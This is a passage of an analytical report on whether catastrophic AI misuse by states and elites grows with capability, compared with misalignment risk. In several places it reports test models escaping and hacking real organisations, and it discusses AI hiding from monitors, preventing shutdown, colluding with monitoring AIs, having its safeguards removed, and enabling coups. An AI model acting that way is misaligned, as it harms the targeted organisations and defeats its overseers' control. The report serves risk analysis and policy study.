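# Catastrophic AI misuse by states and powerful elites, and whether it grows with AI capability

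## Misuse, misalignment and who does the misusing

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe on purpose (misuse), and an AI system might cause one against the wishes of everyone who built or uses it (misalignment). A common view is that the danger from misuse comes sooner, but the danger from misalignment overtakes it as AI improves. Critics reply that this is true at most of misuse by terrorists and criminals, and that the danger from governments, armies and the heads of AI companies keeps growing as AI improves.

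Part of the critics' complaint is that researchers have spent years on making AI do what its makers want, and that this work gets too much attention. The post *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that the real threat is an old one, "humans deliberately using power stupidly, selfishly or both". This argument is incomplete because a lone attacker and a head of government both use power deliberately, but AI adds different things to what each already has.

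### Two kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system that does what they ask. Examples include having a chatbot write scam letters and generating fake sexual images of a real person. Such harms are well known, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little systematic data on how often they happen. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei cites a larger-scale case, the Chinese government's use of AI-based surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, so he belongs to one of the groups whose power this report examines.

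A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). The test measured hacking skill, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking (Tarre, *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident*, 2026). Anthropic made a similar disclosure later that month (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). The OpenAI case is far milder than an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for aims of their own. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, and they hacked a target nobody had given them.

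Other writers draw the line between misuse and misalignment differently, which affects any claim about which danger is larger. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count an act as misuse only if the user goes "against the intent of the developer". They define misalignment as harm that the AI knowingly causes against that same intent. If the head of an AI company had the firm's own system help overthrow a government, the act would be neither, because it would not go against the developer's intent. It would also fall outside their two other areas of risk, which are mistakes, where the AI does not know that it is doing harm, and structural harms, which a change in one person's behaviour would not have prevented. Shah and colleagues state that the list is not exhaustive. The gap probably arises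 because they sort dangers by the countermeasures a developer can take, and a developer has few countermeasures against itself.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, by contrast, uses "misuse" broadly, for any catastrophe that follows from human decisions about AI, including reckless ones. By this definition, a government that rushes a badly tested weapon into service and ends up in a war nobody wanted has misused AI. The Center contrasts these "misuse risks" with "accident risks", such as a takeover by a misaligned system. The definition given at the start falls between the two usages, since it includes a developer's own harmful use but excludes recklessness.

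Some events would be both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its parameters out of the company.

### Catastrophe, capability and uplift

In this report, "catastrophe" means harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or the lasting loss of a whole population's power to govern itself, so scam letters don't count. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a stricter definition, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A dictatorship that killed relatively few people could meet even that definition if it were permanent and ruled everyone, so counting only deaths would understate the harm states and elites might do.

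AI capability means the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. The most capable systems at any time are called frontier models. Amodei says in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that in 2026 these models write most of the code at the major AI companies. They can also carry out multi-step hacking operations, especially when someone has removed their safeguards, as Axios concluded from the July break-in in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest models, and Amodei ranks China second only to the United States. The public cannot use all of these companies' models. Tarre reported that one of the models in OpenAI's test was a pre-release model, so a company's staff may be working with a system that outsiders have never seen.

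Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with the other tools available to it. If someone could have got just as far with a library and a search engine, AI provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Amodei writes that Anthropic's tests for biological weapons in mid-2025 suggested that language models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The company responded by releasing its next models under stricter protections. The estimate is tentative and comes from the developer. Amodei also doesn't give the starting probability, so doubling could mean a rise from one in a thousand to one in five hundred, or from one in four to one in two.

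Access matters as much as capability. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These safeguards don't work on an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Users can often remove the model's trained refusals with a little further training, as Shah and colleagues note. Someone who steals a closed model's parameters gains the same freedom.

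### Three classes of misuser

*Alignment is not all you need* says that people usually think of AI misuse as the work of terrorist groups, criminal gangs and disturbed individuals. The post adds that some large problems would remain even if alignment were perfectly solved, and that these are often overlooked but perhaps count as misuse too.

Small groups are individuals, gangs and terrorist organisations without the resources of a state or a large company. States act through their governments and armed forces. Elites are the people at the top of states and AI companies, such as heads of state, senior officials and chief executives. They are a separate class because they can't use their institution's resources however they like. For example, a president can use the chain of command to fight a foreign enemy but has to get round it to cancel an election.

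| | Small groups | States | Elites inside states and AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Usually limited | Their own scientists, engineers and officers | The institution's experts, for as long as they go along |
| Money | Savings, donations, crime | Taxes and borrowing | Budgets they direct but do not own |
| Materials | Whatever they can buy or steal | Laboratories, factories, arsenals | Officials: the state's stocks. Company leaders: little of military use |
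| Computing power | Rented access or a downloaded model | Large purchases, or seizure of data centres on their soil | Company leaders: the largest data centres and unreleased models |
| Legal authority | None | They make the law and command the forces | Officials: the powers of their office. Company leaders: none over the public |
| Motive | Grievance, ideology, profit | Security, conquest, control of their own people | Gaining power or keeping it |

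Amodei makes a similar distinction in his essay. He pictures advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields. Small groups might rent a few of these geniuses to destroy things, while a large actor might own all of them and use them to take power. The second danger worries Amodei more, "likely substantially more so". He lists the actors that concern him in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies competitive in AI, non-democratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies.

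A small group needs both skill and motive to kill on a large scale. Amodei suspects that people with one tend to lack the other, because someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a career and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve gas sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins appears to have been behind the American anthrax letters of 2001. Neither used an agent that spreads from person to person. Amodei fears that AI will give a trained molecular biologist's skill to people who already have the motive.

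Amodei thinks the strongest objection to this is that such people may not use AI's help even if they have it. A biological attack needs months of patience, may infect the attacker and cannot easily be aimed at particular victims. This is a fair point about the typical person with a grudge, but among millions of people over several years, a single exception would be enough for a catastrophe.

The need to obtain physical materials gives only limited protection against biological weapons. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. No US federal rule required them to screen the order. The need for materials gives more protection against nuclear weapons, because fissile material is scarce, governments guard it, and a chatbot's advice cannot supply it.

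States already have skill, money and materials. AI might let them achieve more with these resources, possibly even a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on rivals without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Computing power limits what a state can gain. A government that seized a foreign company's data centre could, as Amodei points out, run frontier models on it, but would not learn how to build better ones by doing so.

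States differ from other actors most in their legal authority, which makes their misuse harder to identify. Unlike a terrorist, whose plan is a crime from the first step, a government may stay within the law throughout. Amodei thinks the American constitution would probably allow the authorities to record every conversation held in public, and AI could use the recordings to identify who is loyal. A government's purpose can also be unclear. Drones have helped Ukraine to defend itself, but more autonomous ones could follow citizens around. Amodei wants democracies to have such weapons but fears how they might use them at home. State misuse therefore cannot be defined as illegal use, and people who agree on the facts will sometimes disagree about whether a programme counts as misuse.

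Leaders of AI companies have the models, the experts and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, but in Amodei's account they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Officials have those but may lack the models. Both are constrained by needing other people to carry out their orders. Shah and colleagues observe that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on human help. This underlies the worry about AI-enabled coups, in which a few people seize a state by relying on AI for work that used to need many supporters.

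### Level, growth and order of arrival

Calling one of these dangers "bigger" than another can mean that it is larger now, that it is growing faster, or that it will arrive first, and the ranking can depend on which meaning is used.

The level of a risk is its probability multiplied by its severity. In an invented example, a small group has a 1 per cent chance this year of killing a million people, an expected loss of 10,000 lives, while a state has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 100 million, an expected loss of 100,000. The war is the larger risk even though it is less likely. If AI then improves, doubling the chance of the small-group attack but raising the chance of the war by only a tenth, each risk grows by 10,000 expected deaths, and the state risk is still more than five times larger.

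Evidence that AI makes some attack easier therefore doesn't show how high the risk is. *Argument for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists this as an objection to the reasoning that AI will make projects to destroy the world easier and so more likely to succeed. That reasoning may well be sound, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

The disputed claims are about whether risk grows with AI capability, so growth should be measured against capability rather than calendar years. Over the same years, companies also add safeguards, defenders repair their systems and governments buy more AI. If defences improved fast enough, a risk could fall from one year to the next even while rising capability pushed it up.

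Amodei suggests an order in which dangers first become real as AI capability rises. He writes that the risk of AI-assisted hacking is already here, biological risks may soon follow, and serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". He doesn't say how large each risk is. Later in the same essay he discusses the seizure of power by governments or companies, but he doesn't say where it falls in this order.

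The incident record fits the early part of that sequence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses incident data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, found misuse and crime among the risks already more pronounced in actual incidents. Such records are good evidence of which harms have occurred and how often, but weak evidence about catastrophes, which are rare and mostly still hypothetical. An earlier danger also need not shrink when a later one appears. Whether misalignment becomes the greater risk beyond some level of capability could depend on whether it is compared with misuse by small groups or by states.

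## The view that misuse comes first and misalignment overtakes it

David Dalrymple (davidad), an AI safety researcher, has argued that people must deal with misuse before accidents, because catastrophic misuse becomes possible at a lower level of technology. Accidents here include an AI system turning on its operators. He was replying to someone who thought misuse had little to do with alignment, since people can misuse any tool, even a hammer. Dalrymple said he wanted advanced AI not to cause any catastrophe, including through misuse.

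*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* also puts misuse before misalignment, and bases its argument on how AI products spread. A new system starts with one research group and soon reaches everyone. OpenAI blocked its image generator DALL-E from drawing famous people or pornography, but these were among the first things people made with Stable Diffusion, a rival they could download. Before AI outdoes humans at everything, there will be "a very capable but not-quite-superhuman system", and some people will use it for harm as soon as it can help them.

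The Future Fund, a charitable foundation, had suggested a 15 per cent chance that loss of control over AI would wipe out humanity or drastically curtail its future, if someone built human-level AI by 2070. The essay put the figure at "well below 5%", mainly because humanity must first survive the misuse of weaker systems. For that to be right, misuse and the world's response to it would have to remove more than two-thirds of the misalignment risk. One reader objected that misuse could prevent a misalignment catastrophe in this way only if it too threatened humanity's existence, and doubted that misuse of weaker AI could. This is a good objection to the estimate, but misuse could still come first without being the larger danger.

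Amodei's sequence of hacking, then biological attacks, then AI acting on its own fits the same pattern. His evidence for the first step is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He wants governments to regulate today's frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block a release. He says later models might need rules closer to those for nuclear materials, because they could threaten humanity as a whole. He comes close to saying that the later dangers are larger, but his example of a danger that might need such rules is a severe biological attack, which is misuse.

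In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024 just after he won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, Hinton also says the short-term risks are "mainly to do with people misusing AI" and the longer-term one is AI taking over. He worries that AI will make it easy to design something like Covid, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He says anyone who thinks a takeover is inevitable is crazy.

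All four statements are about which danger comes first. The claim that misalignment becomes the larger danger beyond some level of capability is not explicit in any of them, and it needs a further argument about how fast each risk grows.

### Why misuse needs less capable AI

Someone who misuses AI supplies the goal, decides when to act and notices when something has gone wrong, so the AI only has to do the parts that the person can't. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, had no goals or judgement of its own. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years planning the attack.

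An AI system acting against its makers would have to do all of this itself, while they tried to stop it. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for losing control of AI: the system has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them against human control, and people have deployed it where it can do so. The abilities include hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and preventing people from shutting it down. In February 2026 the researchers judged that no system had these abilities at the required level. AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. That assessment soon became dated, because by July models from two companies had broken out of tests and hacked real organisations. Those models were still far from able to hold out against everyone who wanted to stop them.

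Taking over is also harder than causing a disaster, because an AI that seizes power has to defeat every attempt to reverse the takeover, while a terrorist needs to succeed only once. The view that misuse comes first is therefore convincing for attacks that a skilled person could almost manage alone. It is less convincing for misuse that aims to seize power, since a general who wants to take over a country without human helpers may need AI nearly as capable as one that could take it over for itself.

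### Why misalignment risk would then grow quickly

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. More capable systems can do more of their reasoning in ways that people can't read, so they are more likely to end up working against their developers without anyone noticing. Companies will use them more and check them less, because doing so is productive. The systems will also be better at escaping and gaining power. These effects multiply, so if better AI doubled the chance that a system was misaligned, the number of opportunities it had, and its chance of success with each, the risk would rise eightfold.

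The post offers rough guesses, which it calls very uncertain. AI that makes AI research three times faster would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5 per cent at ten times faster, and to 25 per cent for AI that can just about do all the research without people. These guesses assume that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, so they are not forecasts of what will happen.

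Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with positions at Harvard and OpenAI, is more hopeful in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He says current models misread instructions, cut corners and cheat, but generally don't pretend to do a task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. As long as that holds, one AI can monitor another with little danger that the two will conspire. Barak expects misalignment to either grow or shrink as AI improves, rather than stay level. He thinks companies could make it shrink with existing methods, given enough effort and investment, but says "this remains to be seen".

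### Why small-group misuse might level off

Misalignment is more likely to overtake misuse if misuse stops growing. The argument that it will stop starts with the small number of people who want to kill large numbers of strangers. Better AI can raise their chance of success, but not above 100 per cent. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds today (an invented figure), AI could double the success rate six times, to 64 per cent, leaving little room for further increases.

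The risk of misuse might rise steeply at first if, as Amodei fears, AI gives a biologist's skill to people who want to kill but lack the ability. He compares this help to technical support, with the AI guiding someone of average ability through each step for weeks or months and helping when a step fails. In January 2026 he thought models without safeguards were probably close to being able to do this for someone with a science degree outside biology. How much such help adds for novices has to be measured in trials. But once everyone with the motive also has the skill, further improvements in AI can't raise the risk in this way again.

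This limits how often attacks succeed, but not how much harm each one does. Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. It might be that nothing on Earth could break them down, so they could spread and crowd out other life. Scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria might be possible within "one to few decades", and Amodei fears that much more capable AI could make them possible sooner. He also doubts that willing attackers will stay scarce. The 9/11 hijackers spent a long time preparing, so people with nothing to lose can also be patient.

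Safeguards are another reason to expect levelling off. Besides training its models to refuse, Anthropic runs a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. On some models, this program accounts for nearly 5 per cent of running costs. Amodei says it resists even sophisticated attacks, but he worries that competitors will save money by not running one. Open-weight models also keep improving, and such safeguards don't constrain them. Barak therefore regards refusals as a way to "buy time" for building other defences, such as early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines and screening of DNA orders.

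Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security. Companies neglect security partly because programmers fixing bugs aren't building new features, and cheap AI programmers would let companies do both. Hospitals and town halls that can't afford security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch their networks day and night. He also argues more generally that if defenders have much more computing power than attackers, and more computing power means more intelligence, then defenders can anticipate attacks and find responses that the attackers never thought of.

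The outlook for biology is worse. Amodei points out that a virus spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require millions of people to act together quickly. Barak is unsure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in biology. Levelling off is therefore most plausible for hacking and least plausible for biological attacks, the form of small-group misuse that matters most for catastrophe. Amodei considers hacking much less likely to kill people than a biological attack.

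### The crossover claim

Stated exactly, the crossover claim is about two curves on a graph. The horizontal axis shows AI capability, and the vertical axis shows the level of risk over some fixed period such as a year. One curve is for misuse and the other for misalignment. The claim is that at some level of capability, *c\**, the curves cross:

- below *c\**, misuse risk is greater than misalignment risk;
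- above *c\**, misalignment risk is greater than misuse risk.

The curves for misuse risk and misalignment risk cross only once, so misuse never becomes the larger risk again. The statements about which risk comes first support the left side of the graph, where misuse is higher. The right side holds only if misalignment risk grows faster for long enough to catch up and then stays ahead.

Redwood Research's guesses show how misalignment could overtake misuse. Redwood puts the risk of takeover by misaligned AI at 0.25 per cent when AI triples the speed of research, and at 5 per cent by the time AI makes research ten times faster. If misuse stayed as bad as a 2 per cent chance of AI takeover, misalignment would start as the smaller risk and become the larger one. If misuse risk instead grew to 6 per cent and then to 30 per cent, misalignment would not overtake it. These misuse figures are invented,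 and nobody in this debate has published an estimate of how misuse risk changes with AI capability.

This view's most important assumption is that misuse can be drawn as a single curve. Total misuse risk combines the risk from small groups with the risk from states and elites, so if the first levels off while the second keeps rising, the total still rises. The arguments for levelling off are mostly about people who lack skill, depend on someone else's model and face better-equipped defenders. None of these descriptions fits a government with its own weapons scientists and data centres. Barak's argument about computing power might even work in such a government's favour, since it could have more computing power than its opponents.

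A single horizontal axis also leaves out differences in access to models. Terrorists and criminals mostly use models that a company has released, while the company's leaders can use its newest model before release. Different misusers are therefore at different points along the axis at any given time, so the crossing might have happened for one group but not yet for another.

A fair comparison of the two curves would also include the likely precautions against both risks or against neither. Small-group misuse levels off partly because companies add safeguards and defenders improve, but Redwood's misalignment figures leave out any special effort to prevent misalignment. This mismatch makes a crossover look more likely than it is.

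The misuse and misalignment curves probably aren't independent of each other. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that stopping AI from obeying malicious users would achieve most of what is needed to stop it from doing harm that nobody asked for. A reader replied that this requires both AI that doesn't seek power, whoever commands it, and, separately, some way to keep bad people from commanding it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, see a conflict, because many current methods for making AI follow its users' wishes plausibly also make it more useful to malicious users. In that case, work that lowers the misalignment curve could raise the misuse curve.

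Finally, comparing the two curves requires classifying each catastrophe as misuse or misalignment. In his 2024 talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposed dropping this distinction, which he thought unhelpful for both technical work and governance. A commenter on the essay about alignment described a case that is hard to classify, in which someone tells every new AI model to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity. The model that finally succeeds would be obeying its user, so this is misuse, but it would need almost the same abilities as an AI that had chosen the goal itself. Cases like this make the two curves hardest to separate at high capability, where, on this view, misalignment is ahead.

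### The examples behind the claim

This view relies mostly on two examples, a novice who makes a biological weapon with an AI's help and a criminal who uses AI to hack. Both fit the proposed order well because the AI supplies a skill the person lacks. The essay about alignment adds a jilted partner planning revenge, terrorists attacking a particular race, and pranksters on the internet forum 4chan. Only one of its examples, political parties manipulating an election, involves people who may already hold power.

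Governments are missing partly because of how writers classify the dangers. Barak's essay uses "catastrophic misuse" for cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear harm. It puts the takeover of a democracy by a few people under a separate heading, "concentration of power", although Barak says this danger particularly concerns him. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing covers hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates research. He discusses seizures of power elsewhere in the same essay, under civil liberties. Both writers recognise the danger from powerful people, but a reader who compares only the headings "misuse" and "misalignment" will miss it.

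War is missing from these examples too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks war as the biggest misuse threat, because it is so destructive and because AI technologies that could destabilise relations between states seem feasible soon. The Center's broad definition of misuse includes reckless decisions, so some of these wars would not count as misuse in this report, though a planned war of conquest would.

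The choice of examples also affects policy. If the typical misuser is a terrorist using a chatbot, it makes sense to restrict the best models to governments and trusted companies. Barak warns that such restrictions could make matters worse if the danger is that a few people gain too much power. He would keep restrictions narrow and make sure that courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens have strong AI of their own.

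## The view that misuse by states and elites grows with capability

Amodei worries more about large actors seizing power than about small groups causing destruction. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so he sees that danger as coming from the strongest actors. Destruction can be easier to cause than to prevent, so even weak attackers matter, and there are many more of them than strong ones.

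The case that the danger from states and elites keeps growing as AI improves has four premises:

1. The worst of these harms need more capable AI than exists today.
2. Computing power and institutions multiply what AI provides, and states and large companies have most of both.
3. The wish to gain or keep power is common and lasting.
4. Governments and company leaders face fewer outside checks than terrorists do.

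If all four hold, this danger could keep rising after small-group misuse had levelled off. It would not rise forever, because the chance that a seizure of power succeeds also can't exceed 100 per cent. But better AI could enable more leaders to attempt one, and it could let the winner take more, such as several countries instead of one.

### Harms that need better AI

Amodei describes four tools for seizing power. Millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by AI, could defeat any army and follow every citizen. AI surveillance could read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. A personal AI agent could get to know someone over years and gradually change their opinions. AI could also advise a ruler on strategy, as a "virtual Bismarck". All four depend on his "country of geniuses". He notes that most drones in Ukraine are not fully autonomous.

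In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. This progress could produce insect-sized armed drones, small enough that one large hangar could hold one for every person on Earth. If robots also expanded industry a thousandfold, governments could build far more nuclear warheads than they have now.

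These extreme cases need better AI, but other harms don't, such as China's current use of AI surveillance against the Uyghurs. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that many of the most dangerous capabilities might arrive before AI transforms the whole economy. In its full 2024 report, Samuel Martin expected AI to make biological weapons and cyberattacks more dangerous first. Martin thought autonomous drones and automated military command were more than five years away, and weapons in orbit further still.

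State misuse therefore starts earlier than the first premise implies. The later weapons are not always deadlier, since an engineered disease might kill more people than a drone swarm. The premise is most convincing for seizing and holding power, which takes many kinds of work at once. Even there, the evidence for some tools is thin. Martin, for example, found no evidence that AI persuasive enough to control a whole society's beliefs was imminent.

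### What computing power and institutions add

A terrorist who rents a better model gets better advice, but a government with its own data centres could run millions of copies of such a model, and it has the laboratories, factories and officials to act on their advice. The Centre for Future Generations expects that power may become concentrated among those who control the models, chips and data centres, including companies as well as states.

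A small lead could also widen. If two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, the larger one always stays the same number of times bigger. MacAskill shows that this changes if growth itself speeds up. In his toy example, an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead of its rival. The leader's economy is then

e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

times as large as the rival's. That is about 20 times at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2, although both follow the same path and the leader merely started earlier. Amodei fears a similar runaway lead in AI itself, because each generation of AI helps to build the next.

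The example assumes that the rival can't copy, steal or buy what the leader has invented. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks technology spreads too easily for one country to gain a military lead equivalent to a hundred years or more. Large institutions are also slow to adopt new technology. An army may need years to buy and deploy a new system, while a small group can download a model the day it comes out.

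Amodei argues that even if rival states all gain equally from AI, each government could still repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI to defend itself. He compares the result to the rival dictatorships in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. So a government needs a lead over other states to conquer its neighbours, but not to control its own citizens.

### Motives and incentives

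Far more people want power than want to release a plague. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), made a similar distinction between two ways technology could devastate civilisation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, so his threshold is much higher than the millions of deaths that count as a catastrophe in this report.

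Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from carrying out secret plans, no authority can reliably settle global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He describes several kinds of vulnerability, two of which matter here:

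- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people with unusual motives make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but hundreds might each destroy a city.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to find and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would survive, so each would be afraid to wait.

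Small-group misuse resembles Bostrom's first type, because the danger comes from a capability spreading until it reaches someone willing to use it. State misuse resembles his second type, in which even a leader with ordinary motives might attack. But the second type covers only mass destruction, so it leaves out a coup that kills few people but permanently ends self-government. It also includes some recklessness, which is not misuse as defined here because nobody wants the harm. An example would be testing an atomic bomb despite a known 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first.

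Bostrom's distinction shows that the third premise is too simple. A leader who wants power must also expect to gain from a war before starting one. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that wars of conquest are now rare, and thinks a state would prefer subtler methods unless a technological edge made conquest almost trivially easy. If AI provided that edge, leaders who now see no point in attacking might change their minds. The incentive to misuse AI could therefore grow with capability even if leaders became no more ambitious.

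Incentives can also weaken as technology improves. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because their submarines were hard to find, and this made a first strike less attractive. AI that helped states hide or protect their forces might have the same effect. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable to "easy nukes", and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

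That warning matters because protecting against one kind of misuse could make the other worse. Bostrom argues that a general defence against "easy nukes" would need constant surveillance of everyone, which is one of the tools Amodei fears a government could use. In one of the Center's scenarios, democracies introduce temporary surveillance after a series of terrorist attacks and never remove it. Martin rated this scenario's plausibility at only 3 out of 10, though he thought milder versions were much more likely.

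### The checks on rulers

Police and courts can act against terrorists, and AI companies can close their accounts. These checks are weaker against a government, which commands the police and can change the laws that courts and companies must follow. The main outside check on a government is other states, some of which have nuclear weapons, but Amodei is not sure that nuclear deterrence would work against a country with far better AI.

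Rulers face stronger checks from inside their own institutions. As MacAskill notes, even dictators rely on supporters who can abandon or overthrow them. Democracies also limit their rulers by law. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the army for law enforcement. But these limits work only if enough officials and soldiers respect them.

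The fourth premise is therefore right about outside checks, but it omits a ruler's need for human help, which automation would reduce. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that they would leave too few "fingers on the button", letting a handful of people run an army of drones without anyone else's help. The research organisation Forethought has studied how such a group might carry out a coup. Obedient machines might also help the group stay in power indefinitely.

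This part of the danger might grow slowly at first and then quickly. If AI does half of an army's work, the soldiers who do the other half can still refuse an illegal order, but their refusal no longer matters much once AI can do nearly all of the work.

### Who is most dangerous

Amodei ranks actors by their access to AI, their initial political power and any history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines strength in AI, autocratic rule and an existing high-tech surveillance system.

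Democracies competitive in AI come second. They have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but leaders might get around these safeguards because AI tools need so few operators. Amodei adds that the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. Non-democratic countries with large data centres come third, because most have no company that builds frontier models.

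Amodei ranks AI companies fourth, and admits that ranking his own industry is awkward. Much of what they would need for an AI dictatorship would be illegal for them to build, or at least very suspicious, but he thinks they could use their products to "brainwash" their users.

The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, finds it "curious" that companies come last in Amodei's order, since anyone who controls an AI able to take over could take over too. This is a good objection if AI becomes that capable. Until then, a president has an advantage over a chief executive because he commands soldiers and police. Once AI could do their work, controlling the best models might matter more than holding office. Amodei's order may suit the near future better than the "country of geniuses" he has in mind.

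Thezvi also thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* develops this into an objection to the whole ranking. It argues that a state is authoritarian because of how it treats its own people, which doesn't make it a threat to anyone else. Judging states by their aggression instead, the article considers the United States much more dangerous than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after 9/11 and the seizure of Venezuela's president.

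Current Affairs is right that repression at home is poor evidence of plans for conquest, but its comparison is one-sided because it omits China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam. A state's past restraint may also reflect what it could get away with at the time, and AI might change that.

The objection challenges the ranking of dangerous actors more than the claim that state misuse grows with capability. If the United States belongs at the top, the most dangerous actor is still a state. Foreign conquest is also only one of the possible harms. A government that used AI to end any chance of self-rule for 1.4 billion people would have caused a catastrophe without invading another country, and Amodei himself says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI.

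His proposed remedy, that democracies "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, is more vulnerable to the objection. Current Affairs warns of a security dilemma, in which each side takes the other's defences for preparations to attack and builds more weapons in response. That could create the incentives to strike first that Bostrom describes.

### What history shows

States have killed far more people than terrorists have. The highest well-known estimate is that governments murdered 262 million people between 1900 and 1999, not counting deaths in combat. Its author raised it from 174 million by adding more deaths in China and European colonies. Critics think the method overcounts. Terrorists killed more than 310,000 people from 1970 to 2014, according to figures that Knoema, a data website, took from the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database.

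That is about 2.6 million deaths a year from governments and 7,000 a year from terrorists, a ratio of almost 400 to one. If the estimate for governments were ten times too high, the ratio would still be nearly 40 to one. The periods differ, and the first includes both world wars, but in the later period the Khmer Rouge government alone caused more than 1.5 million deaths in Cambodia between 1975 and 1979, about five times as many as terrorists caused worldwide in all 45 years.

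The two totals overlap very little. Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* (2023), which uses the same database, explains that the figures exclude state terrorism and lawful warfare. They include attackers who died in their own attacks, so the number of victims is somewhat lower.

Biological weapons show a similar difference in scale. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, although the country had signed a treaty banning such weapons. Aum Shinrikyo had a small team led by Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University. Endo tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but, as Amodei says, lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. An accidental leak of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 killed more than 60 people, several times as many as the cult's sarin attack in Tokyo did.

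However, there is no accepted evidence that the Soviet Union ever used its biological weapons in war, whereas Aum would probably have used a working weapon at once. A state's greater ability to kill therefore doesn't necessarily make it a greater risk, because states may build weapons to deter others and leave them in storage.

These base rates are better evidence about the level of risk than about its growth. They show that some governments will kill millions of people when they can, and that the motive is not rare. But those governments did it without AI, so the figures don't show how much AI would add. Past terrorism may also be a poor guide to future terrorism, since AI could give terrorists the skill that Endo lacked, and one successful plague could kill more people than all terrorists have killed since 1970.

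### War or dictatorship

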